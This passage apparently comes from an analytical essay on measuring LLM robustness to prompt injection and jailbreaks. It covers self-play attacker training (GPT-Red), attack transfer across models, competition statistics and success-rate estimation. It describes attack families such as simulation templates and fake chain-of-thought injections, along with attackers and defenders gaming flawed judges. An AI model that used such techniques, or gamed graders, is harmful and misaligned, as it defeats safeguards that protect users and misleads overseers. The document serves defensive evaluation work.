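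Most of the extra compute goes into training more attacker-defender pairs, and the amount can be modest for small models. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes three separately seeded runs that co-trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker and a small defender, Phi-4-mini, using one graphics processor per job. Filling in the matrix afterwards requires no further training.

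### GPT-Red's two matrices

Using checkpoints from a single self-play run, Wallace and colleagues tested attackers against earlier and later defenders on direct prompt injection. Later attackers did better against nearly all the defenders, while the earliest attackers did poorly.

If the attacker had forgotten its old methods, or if the two sides had cycled through the same few strategies, some later attackers should have done worse against early defenders. The matrix is therefore good evidence that the attacker kept improving. It doesn't show whether the defenders had overfitted to this attacker, because every attacker in the matrix came from the same run.

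Wallace and colleagues also trained attackers against a fixed defender. These attackers did well mainly against the defender they had trained on. Liu and colleagues' attacker, which also trained against a fixed defender, narrowed in a similar way. A narrow attacker can still be a good test of the defender it trained against, but its failure against another model is weak evidence that the other model is robust.

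The other matrix came from an early GPT-Red run, in which one attacker trained against nine frozen defenders. Wallace and colleagues took the attacks it had found against each defender and replayed them on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer well, and they concluded that the attacker had learned the behavior they wanted, which was to probe each defender and tailor its attacks.

A tester who had only the replays could easily have overestimated each defender's robustness. Each would have held up fairly well against attacks written for some of the others, even if the same attacker had already found different attacks that worked on it. As attackers get better at tailoring attacks to a particular defender, a failed replay becomes weaker evidence of robustness.

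In this matrix, tailoring raises the diagonal, the opposite of the pattern in the three-pair example. The nine defenders were frozen, so only the attacker could adapt.

Wallace and colleagues also replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on older models, up to GPT-5.2. The attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models as on the later ones. This suggests that the later models were more robust to these attacks. However, OpenAI had included attacks from GPT-Red's precursors in training starting with GPT-5.2, so some of that model's improvement may come from training on similar attacks.

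### Attacks that crossed between developers

A public contest in 2025, whose scenarios OpenAI later used to compare GPT-Red with human testers, provides evidence on transfer between different developers' models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action without showing any sign of it in its final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

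The researchers then sampled up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and replayed them once on every model that could process them. The results depended heavily on where the attacks came from:

| Attacks found on | Number of attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% | 44–81% |
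| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | Over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that had beaten the most robust model also worked on many other models, while attacks that had beaten a vulnerable model rarely worked on robust ones. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that simple tricks are enough to beat a vulnerable model, but that getting past strong safety training requires exploiting a more fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions.

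Selection may explain part of the pattern. Attacks on Opus succeeded in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the contest's main rounds, so the 44 successful attacks come from a small set of scenarios that may have been easier to attack on every model. Participants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for others, which Dziemian and colleagues say may have inflated the transfer rates. Even so, transfer rates of 44% or more on every other model are strong evidence of shared weaknesses.

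In another example, the researchers found 63 nearly identical attacks from one participant, all using a template that presented the conversation as a simulation. Together, they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Such a template is useful because an attacker has to change only a few words to make it work on a new target.

A model's average replay rate is less informative than the full matrix because it depends on the mix of attacks in the collection. Attacks from the whole collection succeeded on Opus 2.5% of the time, or about 67 times. The 44 attacks found on Opus were less than 2% of the collection, but at least half of them worked on it again, so they made up about a third or more of those successes. A collection with more attacks found on robust models would have given Opus a higher rate.

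The same caution applies to models that were added after the contest. The collection succeeded 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, which no participant had attacked, and 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison favours the newer model, because 344 of the attacks were included for having worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But even if all 344 had worked again, the remaining attacks would have succeeded about 37% of the time on that model. Gemini 3 Pro therefore seems more robust to these attacks, but the results don't show how it would fare against people who could tailor their attacks to it.

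Dziemian and colleagues released 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models. Replaying these attacks on one of those closed models would be almost worthless as a test, because the set includes only attacks that had already failed on that model and would almost certainly fail again.

### Moving a trained attacker

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* tested a different kind of transfer. Its attacker, IHO, trained on one model and then wrote new jailbreaks for a target model without further training. The attacks succeeded most often when the target was the model IHO had trained on, and still succeeded often when the two models were about equally robust.

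When the models differed greatly in robustness, attacks transferred less well in both directions. Attackers trained on weakly defended models did poorly against robust ones, as in the contest. But attackers trained on robust models were also less effective against weaker ones, whereas the contest's attacks on Opus worked well on weaker models. The paper's explanation is that attackers trained on robust models compensate for defences that weaker models lack. The tasks also differ, since IHO writes jailbreaks and the contest used prompt injections. So whether attacks on a robust model also work on weaker ones seems to depend on the kind of attack and attacker.

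A transferred attacker can do better than one trained on the target. Against GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model with an undisclosed filter, an IHO attacker trained on the open model Qwen2.5-32B succeeded on 92.5% of requests, compared with 85.0% for the one trained directly on GLM. The researchers suspect that Qwen's weaker defences gave the attacker more successes to learn from early in training.

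GLM had not trained against either attacker, so its higher failure rate against the outsider can't be a sign of overfitting. A developer who compared a co-trained attacker with one stronger outside attacker could easily mistake the outsider's strength for overfitting by the defender. The full matrix avoids this problem because differences in the attackers' general strength cancel out.

### Models that share their weaknesses

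Testing more models adds less evidence when the models are related. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest with 22 models, in which attacks transferred especially well between models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

Attacks can transfer between models because of shared training. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found that jailbreaks transfer better between models whose internal representations of text are more alike. When the researchers made models more similar through distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, jailbreak transfer increased in all three pairs they tried. Two models with different names may therefore be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks if one learned from the other's outputs.

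A standard formula shows how much this can matter. If the results for *n* models have an average correlation of ρ with each other, their mean is about as precise as the mean of

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent models. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.8. An attack that fails on all ten may have met little more than one or two distinct defences. The same goes for success. An attack that works on five descendants of one base model shows a weakness in that family, while one that works on five unrelated models suggests a more general problem.

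Shared training data can also make old attacks look weaker than they are. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating developer the attacks that had worked on its own models and on open-weight models, to help it improve robustness. If a developer trains its next model on these attacks, replaying them on that model will mostly test whether the training worked.

Finally, a shared judge can distort every entry in the matrix. If all three pairs in the earlier example had trained with a judge that overlooks one type of harmful answer, all three defenders could be prone to giving that type of answer, and the same judge would miss it throughout the matrix. To detect this, the tester needs a judge that none of the training runs used, and should check some of that judge's decisions by hand. The contest was less vulnerable to this problem because in 39 of its 41 scenarios a program checked whether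 the agent had taken the harmful action.

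## How much does a low measured rate say about many attempts?

OpenAI reports that GPT-Red's direct prompt injections against GPT-5.6 Sol succeed 0.05% of the time, or once in 2,000 attempts. A real attacker may be able to try thousands of times. Their chance of eventually succeeding depends on whether the defender has a small chance of failing in every scenario or a large chance in a few.

### Four rates from one test

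Suppose an attempt in scenario *s* succeeds with probability p_s, and repeated attempts in the same scenario are independent. All *k* attempts then fail with probability (1 − p_s)^k. A tester can report four different rates:

| Rate | Formula |
|---|---|
| Success per attempt, averaged over scenarios | $\bar{p} = \mathbb{E}_s[p_s]$ |
| Share of scenarios broken within *k* attempts | $\mathbb{E}_s[1-(1-p_s)^k]$ |
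| Share of scenarios that can be broken at all | $\Pr_s(p_s > 0)$ |
| Success per attempt in the worst scenario | $\max_s p_s$ |

No finite test can measure the third rate exactly, so testers report the share of scenarios that anyone broke during the test.

The next table shows three imaginary defenders, each with a rate of 0.05% per attempt. The attacker picks one scenario at random and keeps trying there.

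| Where the defender fails | 1 attempt | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts | Worst scenario, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In every scenario, 0.05% of the time | 0.05% | 39% | 99.3% | 0.05% |
| In one scenario in 10, 0.5% of the time | 0.05% | 9.9% | 10% | 0.5% |
| In one scenario in 1,000, 50% of the time | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |

Repeating an attack makes success almost certain against the first defender but helps very little against the third. However, an attacker who knows the third defender's weak scenario needs only two attempts on average to succeed.

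The attacker may also switch scenarios. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats repeated attempts at one request separately from attempts that each use a new, random request. If the attacker uses a new scenario every time, each attempt has the same 0.05% chance of succeeding, so each of the three defenders has a 39% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 attempts. A thief can spread attempts over many users this way only if they are willing to take anyone's data, rather than one particular person's.

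Some researchers instead use *k* attempts to measure how reliable an attack is. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as broken only if all *k* attempts succeed. An attack that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only a 3% chance of succeeding in all five.

### Telling the cases apart

A tester can't tell from the overall rate which of the three defenders they are facing. Suppose the tester lets the attacker make one attempt in each of 20,000 scenarios and sees ten successes, the expected number for all three. The tester can then let the attacker try another 20 times in each of the ten scenarios where it succeeded. Those 200 attempts should produce about 100 successes against the third defender, one against the second and probably none against the first. Telling the first two apart takes more repetitions.

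Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 chat models 100 harmful requests and sampled 49 replies to each at various levels of randomness. The success rate per reply stayed near 20% except at the highest levels, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose with the randomness. More randomness made success less likely for many requests, but it raised others from practically zero to a small chance, which adds up over 49 replies.

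A tester who stores every result can calculate success within any smaller number of attempts. If *c* of the *M* stored attempts in a scenario succeeded, the chance that *k* of them, picked at random, include a success is

$$1 - \binom{M-c}{k}\Big/\binom{M}{k}.$$

With two successes in 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 19%. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), which uses this calculation for jailbreaks, warns that the attempts must differ from one another. If the attack text never changes and the defender always gives the same reply, 1,000 attempts count as only one. The paper recommends reporting the number of distinct replies per request divided by the number of attempts, which was 0.97 to 1.00 in its main experiments.

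### When no attack succeeds

A test without a single success doesn't show that the true rate is zero. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which *n* independent attempts would all fail only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Under the *rule of three*, a developer needs about 6,000 attempts with no success to claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.05%. Even then, if the true rate were 0.05%, another 6,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of including at least one success.

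A few successes also leave a lot of uncertainty. Five successes in 10,000 attempts give a rate of 0.05%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.016% to 0.117%. If all scenarios are equally vulnerable, that interval puts an attacker's chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts between 15% and 69%.

Readers need to know *n* to use the rule. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on the August versions of the model, gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 1.000 for resisting known prompt injections in connectors, which link ChatGPT to outside services. OpenAI does not give the number of tests beside the score. The upper bound would be 1% if there were no failures in 300 tests, and 0.05% if there were none in 6,000.

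The number of scenarios matters as well as the number of attempts. Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts in each of 100 randomly chosen scenarios and none succeeds. If all scenarios are equally vulnerable, the 10,000 failures imply a rate below 0.03%. But if a few scenarios are very weak and the rest are safe, the tester has in effect only 100 observations, and up to 3% of all scenarios could be weak.

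The bound also applies only to attempts drawn from the same distribution as the test, with the same attacker, mix of scenarios and version of the defender. When Nasr and colleagues tried ready-made attacks on GPT-5 Mini in 80 test cases, none succeeded, so the rule of three puts the success rate of such attacks below about 4%. But their search attacker succeeded in 75% of cases.

### Evidence from public competitions

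Gray Swan, a company that tests models for AI developers, runs public competitions that show what a low success rate per attempt adds up to over many attempts. Gray Swan (2025) reported the results of a challenge held with the UK AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025, in which participants tried to elicit 44 harmful behaviours from AI agents. Gray Swan also ran the 2025 indirect-injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its test results, gives newer and larger totals.

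| Competition | Attempts | Successes | Success per attempt | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent challenge, March–April 2025 | 1.8 million | 62,000 | 3.4% | 22 |
| Indirect-injection contest, 2025 | 272,000 | 8,648 | 3.2% | 13 |
| *Frontier Hazard Tracker* totals | 5.7 million | 157,308 | 2.8% | 26 |

The tracker doesn't label the totals in the last row, so I'm not certain which challenge they cover. They appear directly below the Hazard Hunt of 16 to 27 November 2026, but the tracker lists 24 models for that challenge and the totals cover 26. They can't cover all of Gray Swan's competitions, which have tested 147 models.

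In the indirect-injection contest, a success rate of about 3% per attempt was enough to break every model at least once, as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation confirms in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Most attempts in a competition fail, but an attacker can keep the ones that work, which can greatly raise the success rate. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* used data from the 2025 agent challenge to build a benchmark on which attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time against all the agents tested.

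Success also varies between people. In the tracker's totals, 1,179 of 4,508 participants (26%) achieved at least one break. Participants made more than 1,200 attempts on average. If every attempt had the same independent 2.8% chance of success, 94% of the people who made just 100 attempts would have succeeded at least once. Some participants probably gave up after a few tries, and skill and the choice of target must matter too. In the Hazard Hunt, success per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

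Gray Swan counts each user message in these totals as an attempt. A jailbreak that takes ten messages therefore counts as ten attempts and one success, so the rate per conversation would be higher than 2.8%.

### Success at different budgets

A *budget curve* plots the success rate against the number of attempts or queries, or the money, that the attacker spends. Measuring the far end of the curve is expensive, so researchers have tried to predict it. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* assumes that success probabilities vary between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for values between 0 and 1. With shape parameters *a* and *b*, the share of requests broken within *n* attempts is approximately

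$$1 - \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\, n^{-a}$$

for large *n*, where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 99.95, the average rate is again 0.05% per attempt. The attacker breaks about 11% of requests within 1,000 attempts and 21% within 10,000, so the curve is still rising, but much more slowly than it would if all requests were equally vulnerable.

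The prediction is only as accurate as the assumed distribution. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that researchers have used this approach to extrapolate from 100 attempts to 1,000, but that real success rates do not follow the clean power law the formula implies. A developer making a claim about 10,000 attempts should therefore measure at or near that number.

How an attacker divides attempts between runs also matters. Most of the searches by Nasr and colleagues levelled off early, but results varied a lot between runs. The researchers expected several parallel runs per scenario to achieve a high success rate even against GPT-5 Mini. A flat curve from one long run therefore doesn't show that fresh starts would fail.

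They also point out that an attempt by a person costs far more than an attempt by a program, so it is hard to compare the two by number of queries. The research organisation FAR.AI compares attacks by money instead. Its leaderboard, announced in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimates what an attacker would have to spend to reliably get a model's help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300, while FAR.AI did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. That second result applies only to the methods and budget FAR.AI tried, so it has the same limits as any test with no successes.

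### Judge errors at very low rates

A judge that is accurate enough for ordinary tests can be useless when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose the true success rate is 0.05%, and the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 0.1% of failures. The measured rate will be about 0.145%, and about 69% of the reported successes will be false.

More attempts make false positives worse. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that if a judge wrongly flags a failed attempt with probability *f*, and its errors are independent, it reports at least one success in *K* failed attempts with probability 1 − (1 − f)^K. With *f* at 0.1% and 1,000 attempts per scenario, the judge would report 63% of scenarios as broken even if the defender never failed. For a related reason, OpenAI expects its jailbreak test results for GPT-5.6 to vary more at a high attacker budget, where both the model and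 the judge have to be robust in every scenario.

A tester can remove false positives by checking every reported success by hand, which is practical when there are few to check. If the attacker stops at its first reported success, the tester should do this during the attack. Otherwise a false positive can end the search early, and rejecting it afterwards makes the defender look as if it withstood the whole attack budget.

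Missed successes are harder to find because they lie among thousands of real failures. If the judge catches only one success in ten, a true rate of 0.5% is reported as 0.05%. Even if a tester checks 1,000 randomly chosen "failures" by hand and finds no mistakes, the rule of three means that up to 0.3% of all the "failures" could still be successes, which is six times the reported rate.

Nasr and colleagues describe failures of both language-model and automatic scoring in their appendices. To test StruQ, they rewarded their reinforcement-learning attacker for making a target phrase more likely in the model's reply. The attacker learned to repeat a string many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text. This earned high scores but showed nothing meaningful about the defence. In their human contest, a program checked whether the agent had completed the required actions, and the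 check sometimes failed. Human judges then ruled on submissions that participants appealed. Appeals are good for finding missed successes, but participants have no reason to appeal when the program wrongly credits them with a success.

Using the same judge for training and testing is riskier still. Suppose a defender gives harmful answers to 10% of attacks, and the judge catches only half of them, all of one type. The measured rate is 5%. If the judge's verdicts also serve as the training reward, the defender can learn to avoid that type and keep giving the harmful answers the judge misses. The measured rate then falls to zero, although the true rate is 5%. More attempts scored by the same judge would not reveal the remaining failures.

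Correcting for the judge's known error rate doesn't help in this case. The judge caught 50% of harmful answers before training but catches none afterward, because the only harmful answers left are the type it misses. The tester therefore has to measure the judge's errors again on the finished defender's answers, using people or a judge that had no part in the training. When Ge and colleagues compared their reward model with human raters in this way, the reward model's scores showed a much larger improvement than the human ratings did.

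### Refusals of harmless requests

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so the rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same model, with the same settings and filters, refuses or fails to complete harmless requests. R2D2, for example, resisted some attacks partly because it had learned to refuse commands in general.

For an AI agent, the equivalent check is how many ordinary tasks it still completes. Nasr and colleagues measured this for Gemini 2.5 Pro with various defences added:

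| Added defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Search attacker's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 100% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 90% |
| MELON | 58% | 89% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 90% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 71% |

PIGuard and Protect AI reduced the agent's usefulness equally, but Protect AI stopped far fewer attacks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that such filters would provide even this limited protection if developers tuned them to block acceptably little harmless text.

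Because real attacks are rare, even a filter with a low refusal rate can block many more harmless requests than attacks. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a filter that blocks 1% of harmless requests will block about 100 of them for every attack.

### Comparing rates between studies

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing (*conceptual coherence*), and each test must measure its quantity accurately (*measurement validity*). To meet the first condition, testers have to define what counts as success, which harmful goals the test is meant to represent, and what the attacker may do.

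One published comparison failed the first condition. It reported success rates of 89% for a method that varied the model's sampling settings and 31% for GCG, and concluded that the new method was more effective. But the new method had 392 replies per request to choose from, while GCG had one. A request that produces a harmful reply 1% of the time has a 98% chance of producing at least one harmful reply in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 attempts too, using the suffixes it generates during its search.

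Another study's set of 160 supposedly harmful requests illustrates the second condition. It included questions such as how to use dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of its ten requests about political activities had an answer that would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. A model has not failed when it answers a harmless question, but the study had reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

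Using the same judge for two models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. In one of their calculations, both models have a true rate of 50% and the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. But the measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes a different mix of errors on each model. They therefore recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for every model and attack method.

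Success can mean different things within one project. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, an attack counted only if the agent also completed the user's original task, but their automated attackers only had to get the agent to do the attacker's task. For their main comparison of people and programs, they rescored the human attacks by the easier rule. They also left out cases where the Protect AI filter had deleted the secret the attacker was supposed to steal. Including those impossible cases would have lowered the attack success rate.

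The defenders' safeguards may also differ. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the models in Gray Swan's public competitions run with safeguards around them. OpenAI's jailbreak tests of GPT-5.6 leave out some of the safeguards in the company's products. A difference between the two sets of rates could therefore come from the safeguards rather than the models.

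Finally, an attacker may work better against one model than another. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, in 85 recorded agent tasks. Shade had trained against Claude models, and the report advises caution in comparing its success rates across models. If Shade succeeds less often against another developer's model, that model may be more robust than Claude, or Shade may have learned attacks that work best on Claude.

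## What do the tests of GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red show?

GPT-5.6 almost always resists GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of them and on about 4% of GPT-Red's indirect injections. OpenAI's tests show that some of this resistance carries over to attacks and tasks kept out of training, but unevenly. On the hardest held-out tests, GPT-5.6 fails between 11% and almost 50% of the time. On an outside benchmark, Sol did barely better than GPT-5.5.

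### How GPT-Red works

In 2025, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a forerunner of GPT-Red, an automated attacker that targeted the browser agent in OpenAI's web browser, ChatGPT Atlas. OpenAI then trained the agent on the attacks this forerunner found. GPT-Red covers many more settings, including email, calendars, coding, software functions and ordinary chat.

Wallace and colleagues built most of GPT-Red's training tasks from tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models' skills. The training program pauses the defender during a task, for example when it opens an email, and lets the attacker rewrite part of what the defender is about to read. In some tasks, the attack must be an image, such as a doctored receipt, that leaves the facts the user needs legible.

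GPT-Red starts as a copy of GPT-5.5 and has two tools. One is a terminal for writing files and running code. The other inserts a draft attack into the defender's task, runs the defender from that point and returns the result. The result includes what the defender did, how judge models scored it and often the probability the defender assigned to each piece of text. GPT-Red can therefore write a program that tries many variants, find the one that came closest to succeeding and edit it. In one example, it worked out a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing down the possible numbers.

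Wallace and colleagues tested the value of this feedback with an attacker that had no special training. Given the same number of queries, the attacker succeeded more often when it could see the results of its earlier attempts than when each attempt was independent. This advantage grew with the number of queries.

An attacker rewarded for success will also try to cheat, for instance by changing parts of the task that no real attacker controls. Programs and language models therefore check each final attack, and invalid attacks get no reward. An attack may have to match the format of the tool response it replaces, or stay under a length limit. For jailbreaks, the checks also reject requests that already contain the harmful material and only ask the model to translate it.

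The attacker and the defender learn only from the final attack because the training program discards the trial runs. Wallace and colleagues call GPT-Red's training the largest documented safety training run.

### The order of training

The sequence of events determines what the tests can show:

1. OpenAI trained weaker precursors of GPT-Red and used their attacks to train its production models, starting with GPT-5.2.
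2. It trained GPT-Red by self-play against a varied group of defenders, including its own models up to GPT-5.5.
3. After finishing GPT-Red, it generated prompt injections with it and added them to GPT-5.6's training.
4. It tested GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red and with attacks from other sources.

GPT-5.6 adapted last, because GPT-Red never trained against GPT-5.6's defences. Wallace and colleagues expect each more robust GPT model to help train a stronger attacker. These results lack a test against such an attacker, one trained against GPT-5.6 but never used to train it.

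### Results from the most familiar test to the least

The table orders OpenAI's main results by how much each test differs from GPT-5.6's training. The figures are as OpenAI reported them, so some are the share of attacks that succeeded and others are the share that the model resisted.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result | What was new | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% of attempts succeed | Task settings | The model resists this attacker on similar tasks |
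| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | 95.9% resisted, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 | Attack texts, from a specialised attacker | OpenAI has mostly fixed a known weakness |
| GPT-Red's strongest stored attacks | Over 50% resisted | Attack texts, stronger than those in training | Training on weak attacks helps against stronger ones |
| Held-out datasets and the coding domain | Over 50% resisted, 89% at best | Tasks, and for coding the whole domain | Some resistance extends to other work |
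| GPT-Red in the 2025 contest's scenarios | Under 4% of attempts succeed | Scenarios and goals | Resistance extends to new goals, against the same attacker |
| Human attacks from the 2025 contest | 100% resisted | Attackers, scenarios and goals | These old attacks no longer work |

The second row concerns an attack family that an early version of GPT-Red discovered. The attack imitates a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, so the defender treats planted instructions as its own conclusions. GPT-Red uses this method too, so GPT-5.6 had probably trained on it. The improvement is still large, because an attack that almost always worked now fails 24 times in 25. But the remaining 4.1% success rate is about 80 times the headline rate of 0.05%, even though both figures concern direct injections.

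For the third row, Wallace and colleagues measured how often each of GPT-Red's attacks worked over several trials on a defender. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of the attacks and tested it on the stronger half, which is harder than testing on a random sample. Resistance to the stronger attacks rose during training even though GPT-5.6 wasn't trained on them. But all the attacks came from GPT-Red, so the test doesn't measure how well the model resists another attacker's methods.

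The coding test is also demanding, because GPT-Red had practised on coding tasks while OpenAI kept agentic coding out of GPT-5.6's robustness training. OpenAI gives a single range for the strongest stored attacks, the held-out datasets and the coding domain, with GPT-5.6 resisting 50% to 89% of attacks. Even in the best of these cases, about one attack in nine succeeded.

Some of those failures may be errors in the test. Wallace and colleagues warn that wrong labels, ambiguous tasks and faulty rewards sometimes keep any model from scoring 100%. The stored attacks had also worked before, whereas the 0.05% is an average over everything GPT-Red tried. The gap between the two results therefore exaggerates how much robustness GPT-5.6 loses under unfamiliar conditions, but it is still too wide to treat 0.05% as the model's general failure rate.

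In the fifth row, GPT-Red attacks in scenarios it had not trained on and can adjust to the defender's responses. This is the most informative of OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection. A low rate is good evidence that GPT-5.6 did not just memorise the tasks or goals from its training. It is weaker evidence that GPT-5.6 would resist other attackers, since the model had learned from GPT-Red's style of attack.

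The last row is the only one without an OpenAI attacker. All of its attacks failed on GPT-5.6, and a human check showed that the one apparent success was a grading error. But people wrote these attacks in 2025 to beat earlier models, and stored attacks can't adapt to a new one. The perfect score suggests that GPT-5.6 can resist old attacks, but it is little evidence of what the same people could do with access to the model.

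### What the averages count

On 3 August 2026, OpenAI added GPT-Red's results to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for Sol, the cheaper Terra, and Luna, the fastest and cheapest of the three models. The card defines the attack success rate as successful attacks divided by queries to the defender. GPT-Red may query a defender many times in one scenario, and many of those queries are experiments.

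TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the new average failure rate for indirect injections against Sol as 3.77%. That is a share of queries, whereas GPT-Red's 84% against GPT-5.1 is the share of scenarios in which it found a working attack. Comparing the two figures therefore can't show that failures fell more than twentyfold. If GPT-Red made 20 queries in every scenario, for example, the 3.77% could mean that Sol failed every time in about 4% of scenarios, or exactly once in about 75% of them.

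Better grading also affects the direct-injection results. Some early attackers won by exploiting the program that scored them. In one example, the defender had to avoid certain symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the program wrongly counted as a violation. OpenAI says the tests in the system card use improved grading to remove such ambiguities. That makes the 0.05% a better measure of real failures, but it can't be compared with rates from the older version of the test.

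The results are also specific to certain versions and settings. Wallace and colleagues tested the models at roughly high reasoning, which let them think at length before acting. On 6 August, OpenAI released new versions of Sol and Luna for ChatGPT, while its coding agent Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July versions. OpenAI ran the safety tests of the August versions at their lowest reasoning settings, and for prompt injection it reported only the test on known attacks in connectors. The 0.05% result is therefore for the July version of Sol, and users of the August version can't assume that it still holds.

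### The case for real robustness

OpenAI has good reasons to think that the improvement goes beyond one attacker. GPT-Red breaks nearly all the older models, so its failure against GPT-5.6 can't be due to a broken search. Wallace and colleagues also compared GPT-Red with an ordinary GPT-5.5 in ten held-out scenarios, where each attacker tried to steal data from a Codex agent. Averaged over three runs, the two made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-Red went on to break harder ones after GPT-5.5 stalled.

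A comparison of training methods supports self-play more directly. In it, a smaller GPT-5-series model trained against one of three attackers: a frozen language model that wrote attacks without feedback, a frozen model that could try attacks on the defender and respond to the results, or an attacker that kept learning through self-play. The defender that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up most robust on held-out tests of direct injection. It did better than the defender whose frozen attacker had feedback, which suggests that an attacker's learning from one task to the next adds a benefit beyond feedback within a task.

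However, the held-out tests in this comparison were not fully independent of the training method. OpenAI's direct-injection score averages six benchmarks. Five consist mainly of attacks from OpenAI's own trained attackers, and these attacks may resemble the ones a self-play defender has practised on. The sixth comes from Tensor Trust, an online game in which people write prompt injections against each other's defences. GPT-5.6 did better than GPT-5.1 on all six, so the gain is not confined to OpenAI's attackers.

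Older tests in the system card also show substantial progress. OpenAI planted known attacks in the results of web searches and function calls. GPT-5.1 resisted 42.3% of them, GPT-5.2 56.8%, GPT-5.4 69.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 91.0%. OpenAI does not attribute these attacks to GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 Sol's 9% failure rate on known attacks is a reason not to generalize from the 0.05%.

OpenAI also checked whether GPT-5.6 was more robust only because it had become less capable or refused more requests, using general capability tests and tasks designed to catch needless refusals. It found that normal capabilities were unaffected and concluded that the gains came from better resistance to malicious instructions. It didn't publish the scores, so readers can't tell how small a loss the tests would have detected. But resisting an injection usually doesn't require refusing anything, because in most of the indirect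 tasks the right response is to ignore the planted text and finish the user's work. The defenders in self-play also earned reward for completing their tasks.

OpenAI's researchers describe robustness as far from solved and say that continued self-play has turned up new threats that break existing models. They also point out that the contest scenarios overstate the risk in one respect, because the tests ran without the additional safeguards that protect OpenAI's products.

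GPT-Red had relatively little training on jailbreaks, and the results for GPT-5.6 reflect this. GPT-5.6 made large gains against prompt injection, but in the system card's jailbreak test, where attackers adapt over several turns of conversation, Sol did only about as well as GPT-5.5.

### An outside benchmark

Independent results are less favorable. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a comparison, apparently Anthropic's own, on a benchmark of indirect prompt injections. The chance that an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts was 20.8% for GPT-5.5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's tests, by contrast, GPT-Red's success rate fell with every new model from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6.

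The benchmark also ranks the three GPT-5.6 models in the opposite order:

| Model | GPT-Red's indirect injections, per query | Outside benchmark, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

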